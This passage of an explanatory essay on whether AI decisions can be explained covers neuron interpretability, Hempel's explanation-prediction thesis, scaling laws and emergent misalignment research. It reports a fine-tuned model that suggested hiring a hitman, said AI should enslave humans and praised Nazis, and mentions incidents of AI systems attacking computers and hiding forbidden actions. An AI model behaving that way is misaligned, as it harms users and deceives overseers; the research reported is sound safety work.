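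He uses it to introduce a harder case, in which the proof is too long. If the opponent had two possible replies at every turn, there would be up to 2^11 = 2,048 lines of play to check, and with three replies, up to 3^11 = 177,147. A computer could check them all, but the club player could not keep them in her head. She might still grasp the main idea, for instance that the king cannot escape the corner, and trust the computer for the rest. That may be all she wanted, but it is less than the complete understanding in Yampolskiy's definition.

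The chess example also conflates why the sacrifice was a good move with why the program played it. The forced mate explains why the move was good, but it explains the program's choice only if the program found the mate and played the move for that reason. A program with a learned network might have played the same move because the position resembled others that led to wins, without working out the mate. The mate would then fully justify the move but would not describe what happened inside the program.

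This matters for another of Yampolskiy's arguments, which starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved within a given system of axioms. He argues that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the correspondence doesn't preserve what the decisions are about.

At best, the argument applies to proofs that a decision was correct. When a program makes a decision after a finite number of steps, the record of those steps is a proof that it made that decision. The record may be far too long to help anybody, but Gödel's theorem doesn't address that problem.

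His most direct argument is that people aren't clever enough. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult telling a five-year-old where babies come from, and suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond us, since nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how hard an idea is.

People can also understand things together that none of them could understand alone, by writing ideas down, dividing up the work and inventing simpler ways to explain them. There may still be ideas that no group of people could ever grasp, and we wouldn't understand an explanation that depended on one. But a superintelligence might also make many decisions for reasons we could easily follow.

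### Naming the jobs of neurons

Whether people can explain today's networks is a practical question, and in late 2026 researchers disagree about how much progress they have made. Much of the disagreement is about neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many numbers into one, called the neuron's activation. Researchers had hoped to find out what each neuron responds to and use that to explain the network.

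The early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it did. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead.

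In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each side separately as a "pole". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and researchers did not yet understand 2–4%.

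These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs where someone who had watched it develop would count one. The figures also depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough guide.

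*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives some support using a different approach. It looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is activated by two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

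Suppose the model answers "John" when someone asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. If we know what that neuron does, we know one thing that pushed the model towards the answer. We still don't know what in the question activated the neuron, or why training gave it this function.

It also doesn't establish that the neuron made the difference. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so the model might well answer "John" without this one. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the group may provide an explanation even when no single neuron does. Similarly, the second loan applicant fell short because of many small things.

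Knowing what each part of a model does doesn't explain why the model produced a particular output, just as a bank's staff list doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular loan. To explain the refusal, we would have to know who handled the application and what they passed on to each other. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace which neurons caused an output. They report that neurons describe what a model is doing as compactly as the separate networks that researchers had trained to untangle it.

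Compact descriptions of large models can still be very long. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest version has many more neurons.

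This is consistent with the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested, because each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear function. Nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model produced one word. But that count includes everything needed to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged, and a narrower question, such as why the model closed a string with a single quotation mark, may involve only a few neurons.

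All of these studies used open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the same methods would work on companies' private models, whose designs may be different. Secrecy, as well as complexity, makes those models opaque to outsiders.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of its models, but over the past year has turned towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Part of that work is investigating particular incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. An investigator wants to know what in the situation led the model to act as it did, and can find out without knowing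 how the same model adds 36 and 59.

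## The claim that explaining and predicting are the same thing

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that explaining an event and predicting it take the same reasoning, and differ only in whether the event has already happened. On this view, if an investigator can explain why an AI agent broke into a computer, anyone with the same facts a day earlier could have predicted the break-in. If they were right, a system that nobody could predict, however much they knew, would also be impossible to explain.

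### One argument with two uses

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

The laws involved cover how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. As with the steel ball and the magnet, we explain the event, *E*, by deducing it from the conditions of the case, *C*, and the laws, *L*:

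*C*₁, …, *C*ₖ and *L*₁, …, *L*ᵣ, therefore *E*

The deduction is the same whether someone makes it before or after the event. A person who sees the mercury drop and then finds the premises has explained the drop, while a person who starts with the premises can predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction if someone had thought of it in time.

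Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that many everyday explanations fail this test. A driver may say that her car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have deduced the accident from that alone. They regarded such an explanation as incomplete because it includes no laws and too few of the conditions.

In 1965 Hempel defended the thesis at length in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, dividing it into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, and the second is that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation.

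### Predictions that don't explain

Suppose a storm always follows a sharp drop in a barometer's reading. Wesley Salmon uses this example in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the debate. Anyone who sees the reading drop can deduce from this law that a storm is coming. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both, and holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

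The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger gave the example of a flagpole. If the sun is 30° above the horizon and the pole's shadow is 20 metres long, the pole must be 20 × tan 30°, or about 11.5 metres, tall. This correctly predicts what a tape measure will show, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Presumably, whoever put it up chose that height. The same formula can also be used to predict the shadow's length from the pole's height, and in this case the height does explain the shadow's length, because a taller pole would have cast a longer shadow.

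Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides followed the position and phase of the Moon, and could predict high water from it. As Salmon points out, they had no explanation of the tides until Newton supplied the causal connection.

Hempel discussed a case much like the flagpole. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing, and a physicist can calculate either the length or the time equally easily from the other. He admitted that people are much more willing to say that the length explains the time, seemingly because we can change the length at will and so control the time. Hempel objected that we can also change the time at will, by changing the length.

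This objection leaves out ways of changing a pendulum's swing without changing its length. If we stop it with a finger, it no longer has a swing time, and if we take it to the Moon, it swings more slowly, but in both cases it is still a metre long. The length therefore doesn't depend on the swing time, even though the swing time depends on the length.

Hempel had a different reply for a medical example. Koplik spots, small whitish marks inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but we wouldn't say that the patient had a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggested that we may be reluctant to say so because we doubt that a fever always follows the spots. A small local injection of the virus, for example, might produce the spots without the full disease, and then the doctor's prediction would rest on a rule with exceptions rather than a law.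 Hempel may be right about measles, but this reply doesn't help with the flagpole, because the law that light travels in straight lines is as good as any in his own examples.

Hempel took more seriously an objection from Israel Scheffler and Michael Scriven that some good predictions use no laws at all. A long list of past tosses of a coin lets us predict the share of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain that share. Hempel answered that the prediction may tacitly rely on a statistical law about the coin, which could also be used in an explanation. But he knew that on some theories of probability the list supports the prediction without any law, so he left it as "an open question" whether every prediction is a potential explanation. He conceded no more than that, although the barometer and flagpole examples seem enough to show that some predictions are not.

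### Explanations that don't predict

Hempel firmly held that every explanation is a potential prediction. In his view, we have explained an event only if we have shown that it was to be expected, with certainty or with reasonable probability.

Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but most of them never do; Salmon puts the share who do at about 25%. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that he will not get paresis. If he gets it anyway, she can still explain it by pointing to the syphilis.

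Hempel replied that the syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis. Only someone with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, a lottery, but having a ticket doesn't explain why a man won.

Whether Hempel or Scriven is right depends on what the question compares the event with. Suppose the patient's brother never had syphilis and is healthy. Syphilis is a good answer if the family asks why the patient has paresis and his brother doesn't, but not if they ask why the patient developed paresis when most people with untreated syphilis don't. Similarly, the ticket explains why the man won and his neighbour, who never plays, did not. Hempel requires an explanation to show that the event was to be expected, so in effect he accepts only answers that also set the patient apart from other people with syphilis. Many people who ask why want less than that, and their questions have true and useful answers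 that would not have let anyone predict the event.

Hempel also described how a doctor might complete such an explanation. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer but not others. Suppose those who get it are "radiation-sensitive". Then a patient's exposure and sensitivity together imply the cancer, and anyone who knew both beforehand could have predicted it. But if there is no separate test for sensitivity, the only evidence that the patient was sensitive is that he got cancer.

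Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and denied that they are circular. His best example is the dark lines in a star's light. Astronomers explain the lines by the hydrogen and other elements in the star's atmosphere, and the lines may be their only evidence that those elements are there. The explanation isn't circular, because nobody is using the elements to prove that the lines exist. The cancer example is weaker because "radiation-sensitive" is little more than a label until someone finds another way to detect it, whereas physicists know a great deal about hydrogen besides the lines it causes in starlight.

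Scriven argued that some explanations can't be used to predict. Engineers may conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge because they found signs of fatigue and ruled out an excessive load and outside damage. But only the collapse showed that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down. Hempel replied that he had claimed only that people could have predicted the collapse if they had known how severe the fatigue was. In his view, their ignorance was a practical limit, perhaps temporary, rather than a logical one.

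The answer is consistent, but it makes the thesis much less useful. Under it, people can still often explain an event that nobody could have predicted at the time. A driver deciding whether to cross the bridge gains nothing from the fact that engineers could have predicted its collapse with information they did not have.

Hempel had a better case with radioactive decay. The physicist and philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum theory can completely explain, after the fact, why an atom emitted a particle, even though nobody could have predicted the emission. Hempel replied that the laws give only a probability. For example, an atom of radon has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.82 days. If it does decay, physicists can still cite only that 50% chance, and can't say why this atom decayed and its neighbour didn't. For that question, the explanation has the same limit as the prediction.

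### Evolution and other histories

Another philosopher, Stephen Toulmin, objected by pointing to Darwin's theory of evolution. He wrote that no scientist has used it to predict a new species, yet many competent scientists think it explains a great deal.

Hempel replied by separating the story of evolution from the theory. The story describes what happened, such as when dinosaurs appeared and when they died out, without explaining it. The theory of mutation and natural selection can help explain the extinction, but only together with many facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hempel argued that a biologist with enough of these facts could also have predicted the extinction, or at least that it was probable.

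He was right that people overestimate how much detail the theory explains. But the level of detail also affects what biologists can predict. When a hospital uses one antibiotic heavily, they can predict that resistant bacteria will probably spread, and they can explain that this happens because the drug kills the other bacteria. They may not be able to predict which mutation will make the bacteria resistant. Once they have found the mutation, they can explain how it protects the bacteria, but not why that mutation arose rather than another.

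Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* ties prediction to what the predictor knows, not to when the event happens. On this view, a geologist who expects to find debris from an ancient asteroid impact in an unexamined rock is making a prediction, even though the debris has been there for millions of years. Explanations of past events can then be tested much like any others.

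Cleland argues in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that historical scientists seldom test explanations by their predictions, which are typically too vague for success or failure to be strong evidence. Scientists rarely reject a hypothesis about a particular past event because a prediction failed, and they often accept one that has made no successful predictions. If Cleland is right, scientists can accept an explanation before it has predicted anything successfully, even in the broader sense of prediction.

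### Chaos

Hempel's clearest examples came from systems like the planets, whose state at one time determines their state at any later time. In some systems of this kind, people know the laws perfectly and still can't predict far ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a famous example in 1963, a simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

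d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Here *x* is how fast the fluid turns, with a positive sign for one direction and a negative sign for the other, while *y* and *z* describe differences in temperature. The equations contain no chance. But if two copies of the system start in almost the same state, the gap between them grows exponentially on average. An initial measurement error *δ*₀ becomes

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀*e*^(*λt*)

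after a time *t*, where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.9 for this system. The formula holds only while the error is small, and the error grows faster in some states than in others.

A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, *Δ*. Setting *δ*(*T*) equal to *Δ* and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀)

If the initial error is 0.001 and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 1, the forecast lasts about 7.6 time units. Measuring ten times more accurately adds ln 10/*λ*, or about 2.5 time units, however good the measurements already were. To double the forecast to 15.2 time units, the forecaster would have to measure a thousand times more accurately.

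Suppose the fluid suddenly reverses direction. A physicist who measured its state one time unit earlier can deduce the reversal from the equations, because errors grow on average by a factor of only about 2.5 in that time. She has explained the reversal, and she could have used the same deduction to predict it one time unit ahead, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. To predict it twenty time units ahead, she would have needed measurements accurate enough to be useful even after their errors had grown by a factor of more than 70 million.

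Chaos doesn't refute their thesis, but it makes the words "in time" very important. We can explain an event by starting from the state of the system just before it, but a prediction is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it.

Some less detailed long-range predictions are still possible. The equations keep the same form if *x* and *y* both change sign, so neither direction is favoured, and over a long period the fluid will spend about half its time turning each way. Physicists can also explain why they can't forecast individual reversals, since the growth of small errors follows from the equations.

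### Emergence

The thesis also influenced a debate about whether the parts of a thing can account for everything about the whole. Some philosophers called certain properties emergent, which Hempel and Oppenheim summarized as "unexplainable, or unpredictable" from information about the parts. If explanation and prediction are the same argument, those two words are interchangeable here.

The usual example was water. Believers in emergence held that nobody could have predicted from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen that water would be transparent, or liquid at room temperature. Its weight was not emergent, because anyone could calculate it by adding the weights of the hydrogen and oxygen.

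Hempel and Oppenheim replied that such claims have no clear meaning until we specify three things:

- **The parts.** We can find the volume of a brick wall by adding up the volumes of its bricks, but not by adding up the volumes of its molecules.
- **The facts about the parts that we may use.** One property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way. If we may use that fact, the transparency of water follows trivially.
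- **The theory.** When copper and zinc stand in sulphuric acid, a current flows through a wire that joins them. Nobody could deduce this without a theory of how batteries work, but with one it is easy.

They therefore called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it from a given theory and a given set of facts about the parts. Whether a property is emergent in this sense depends on the theory, the facts, and how the whole is divided into parts. Emergence is "indicative of the scope of our knowledge at a given time", so a property that is emergent today may not be tomorrow.

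The philosopher C. D. Broad had claimed that chemists could learn the properties of a compound such as silver chloride only by studying samples of it. Hempel and Oppenheim answered with the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used patterns among the known elements to predict an undiscovered one, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886.

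This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that some properties are unpredictable no matter what we know. But another of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples shows why "unpredictable" and "unexplainable" need separate definitions. A solution of sarco-lactic acid rotates polarised light. Chemists can predict this if they know that the molecule has a carbon atom bonded to four different atoms or groups, and that solutions of such molecules rotate light. Once the chemists' theory includes that law, the rotation is no longer emergent by Hempel and Oppenheim's definition. Yet a chemist who knew only the law could not say how the arrangement of atoms rotates the light, just as doctors before 1971 could not say how aspirin relieved pain.

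Many scientists now use the word "emergent" differently. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its individual parts do not. A piece of gold is shiny, for instance, but a single gold atom isn't. McKenzie lists unpredictability among the features people associate with emergence, but writes that nobody has established whether it is necessary or sufficient. By this definition, a property can be emergent even if physicists can both predict and explain it, so calling a language model's ability "emergent" doesn't settle whether it can be predicted or whether it can be explained.

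### Explanation and prediction in statistics

Statisticians have had a similar argument about what their models are for. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described two ways of working. In one, a statistician assumes that some equation, plus random noise, produced the data, estimates the numbers in the equation and draws an explanation from them. In the other, the statistician treats the process that produced the data as unknown and looks for any procedure that accurately predicts new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians worked in the first way, and thought that this had led them to many doubtful conclusions. He argued that if an equation predicts badly, the numbers in it describe only the equation, not the process that produced the data.

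Breiman used prediction to test explanations, much as Hempel and Oppenheim had, but he also showed why accurate prediction isn't enough to establish an explanation. Someone choosing five of thirty available measurements to predict an outcome has 142,506 possible sets. Several may predict the outcome almost equally well while suggesting quite different explanations of it. Breiman's own method, the random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for how easily people can understand it.

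Galit Shmueli went further in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), arguing that a false model can predict better than the true one. The average squared error of a model's predictions has three parts:

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model can predict. Bias is how far the model's predictions would be off on average if the statistician repeated the study many times. Variance is how much the predictions would differ between those studies because each has limited data.

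Suppose a bakery sells an average of 102 loaves on sunny days and 100 on cloudy ones, and that sales vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. The baker doesn't know the averages. The true model has a separate average for each kind of weather, so the baker estimates each from ten days of records. The noise is 10² = 100, the bias is zero and the variance of each estimate is 100/10 = 10, so the expected squared error of a prediction is 110.

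The false model ignores the weather and uses one average for all twenty days. Its predictions are off by one loaf on average, which adds 1² = 1 to the error, but its variance is only 100/20 = 5. The total error is 106, so the baker will predict sales better by leaving out the weather, even though it affects them. With fifty days of each kind, both models have an error of 102, and with more data than that the true model predicts better.

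Shmueli notes that leaving out a real cause is most likely to improve predictions when the data are noisy or scarce, when the cause has a small effect, or when it is closely correlated with a variable already in the model. But a baker considering a second shop in a sunnier town needs to know how much difference the sun makes, and can't learn that from a single average for all weather.

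## One regularity predicted without explanation, one surprise explained afterwards

Hempel's critics described predictions that don't explain anything, and events that can be explained only after they happen. Research on language models offers an example of each. Before training a model, developers can estimate how well it will predict text, but there is no agreed explanation of why the estimate works. In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise Nazis. Hardly anyone expected this, but several teams have since partly explained it.

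### Scaling laws

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls predictably, over many orders of magnitude, as developers use larger models and more text. Such patterns are known as scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the most widely used formula in 2022:

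*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, since even a perfect predictor can't always tell which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to its limited training text. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to the results of several hundred training runs and got *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

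DeepMind already had a model named Gopher, with 280 billion weights, which it had trained on 300 billion tokens. For roughly the same computing cost, it could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss for each:

| | Gopher | The smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
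| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, including *E* | 1.99 | 1.94 |

DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher, as the formula predicted.

The fitted numbers are less certain than they look. Kaplan's team had concluded that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its training text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this advice left several early models with too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement over how to scale the two to choices of method, such as which weights to count.

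Lourie's team also showed how easily a researcher can miss the pattern. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's performance accurately. The formula describes performance under well-chosen settings, and small models are especially sensitive to bad ones.

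The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, finds that using more computing power for initial training continues to improve models' capabilities. It adds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, which the formula doesn't cover. The report considers it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

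### What the formula leaves unexplained

The formula can explain some things, such as why Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on nearly five times as much text, and a developer could check this explanation by training the same model on less. But developers are in much the same position as doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1971, because there is no agreed account of why the loss falls as a power of size and text, or why the exponents are near 0.34 and 0.28 rather than, say, 0.5. Without one, it is hard to say at what scale the pattern would stop.

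Most mathematical work on the question has dealt with much simpler models, such as linear ones. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, write that theoretical understanding of scaling laws "remains very limited" and propose a theory for deep networks. They treat a real network as an approximation to an infinitely deep one and ask how quickly its error approaches that of the infinite network. They split the remaining error into parts due to limited training steps, network size and data.

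One of their conditions is that, beyond some depth, no layer of the network magnifies the difference between two inputs. They show that when the conditions hold, the parts of the error due to size and data shrink as power laws, as in the formula. The exponents depend on properties of the network and the problem it is learning.

But Shu and colleagues derive upper bounds, which show that the error falls at least this fast. It might fall faster, so a bound alone does not explain an exponent of 0.34. The theory would be much more convincing if someone used it to calculate the exponent for a new kind of network, and training then produced the same number.

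### From loss to abilities

People who use a model care whether it can translate a letter or fix a bug, and these abilities are much harder to predict than the loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

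Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size, from 50% to 80% to 95%. If only a completely correct number counts, and errors are independent, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, and the jump still matters to someone who needs the whole number, but a researcher could have predicted it from the steady rise in correct digits.

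According to Lourie and colleagues, well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it, and an earlier study found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls before it rises. Lourie and colleagues also cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their training data is the same. So developers may know what an ability depends on without knowing which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

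The usual method converts loss into accuracy by fitting an S-shaped curve for each task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, compared this with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 earlier training runs. The network saw the first 20% of a new run and predicted the model's accuracy on 66 tasks over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the curves. The comparison even gave the curves the model's true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss into accuracy.

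The network predicted some tasks better than others. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, its average error was 0.5 points, while always guessing the task's average would have given an error of 6.6. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the network's error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the average, so it had learned little about that task. The curves' errors were also about four times larger on models with a different design or training text than on repeat runs of familiar models. All the models in the test had 12 billion weights or fewer.

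Hu's network is a newer example of Breiman's trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. A reader can see what the S-shaped curve assumes, but the better forecasts come from the network, which is itself a learned system with 19.5 million weights.

### A model trained on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report the opposite case, a surprise that was explained afterwards. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning it.

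Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended or with human values.

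Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team found this result by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Models trained on insecure code rated themselves as poorly aligned, so his colleague Jan Betley asked them open-ended questions. When asked which historical figures they would invite to dinner, the models sometimes gave lists of leading Nazis.

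To measure the effect, the team asked eight such questions many times. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the team discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. GPT-4.1, a later and more capable model, gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

The team then changed one thing at a time:

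- **Secure code.** When the assistant's code had no flaws, the effect almost disappeared.
- **Requested flaws.** When the user asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared, even though the code was the same.
- **Harmful requests.** A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment.
- **No code.** Training on number sequences that another model had produced under instructions to be evil, with many numbers like 666, also caused the effect, mostly when the test questions had a similar format to the training examples.

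These results answer part of the training question. It mattered that the assistant slipped flaws into code for a user who had not asked for them. Neither flawed code nor a willingness to help with harm was enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* offered a more modest reading, that a harmless reason in the request acts as a strong cue and overrides an effect that would otherwise spread.

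### What experts expected

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find various experimental results, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The researchers rated the team's actual results as highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the statements against humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview recorded in mid-2026, Evans called this "a little survey" and said the team hadn't told respondents what it had found. He also said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

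A surprise rating is less informative than a probability, because one person might call a 1% chance highly surprising and another a 15% chance. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from such ratings. But people answered the survey before they knew the result, and the journal's review process shows why that matters.

One referee called the step from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another, who also knew the outcome, argued that it wasn't surprising at all. Earlier research had found a single internal direction, or pattern of activation, that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could switch off refusal everywhere.

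This explanation conflicts with one of the controls, even though it makes the result seem obvious. Someone who believed in advance that lost refusals would cause the effect should have expected it to be clearest in the model trained to comply with harmful requests. That model did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models, which did, typically kept refusing explicit harmful requests.

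### How common the harmful answers are

The 20% figure comes from eight questions the team selected. On a separate set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. One referee objected to this drop and noted that the other models tested had rates of around 3% or less. The team replied that its main contribution was showing the effect exists, that the exact figure depends on the model and the question, and that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the 48 questions too.

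That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect is real, since the original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers. But it doesn't make 20% a good estimate of how often a fine-tuned model would harm an ordinary user. Evans told AXRP that he didn't know why the rates had these values.

Other researchers have since found that the effect varies a great deal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models several times each, only two showed it consistently. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates may also misbehave in quite different ways.

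*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a bad answer that perhaps should not count as emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may give more such advice when asked "What is your wish?". This may mean only that the model has learned its training topic too well, whereas hostility to people across many topics would suggest a broader change.

### Explanations after the fact

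OpenAI researchers published one of the first detailed explanations in June 2025. They used a second network to separate the model's concepts, then looked for the concepts that fine-tuning had strengthened. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of the study, the strongest included a "toxic persona" feature, an internal pattern associated with a toxic character. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then activated on questions unrelated to code. Researchers could make misaligned answers more or less common by turning such features up or down.

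This explanation addresses the parts question, and the intervention is good evidence that the features help cause the answers. The explanation also fits the mixture of good and bad replies. Evans suggests that the helpful character partly breaks down and the model switches between it and other characters.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* suggests instead that the model is losing the restraints OpenAI had trained into it and reverting towards an earlier state. Betley and colleagues have some evidence against this as a full explanation. They fine-tuned a base model, which had never been trained to be a well-behaved assistant, on insecure code, and it became misaligned too. The test was imperfect because they had to put each question inside a coding task, which made the questions resemble the training examples.

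Neither account explains why training a model on one bad habit should change its whole character. A model could have learned to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that this narrow solution exists. They found it by penalizing changes to the model's answers outside the training topic. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment.

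Of the two solutions, the general one had a lower loss, withstood small disturbances to the model's weights better, and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. The lower loss helps to explain why training tends towards the general solution. Evans suggests informally that this solution might be easier to reach because text written by people contains many characters who are bad in several ways, and very few who are kind and honest about everything except Python code.

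If that is right, something like the bad character should already exist in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity while processing it had to come from the description of the speaker.

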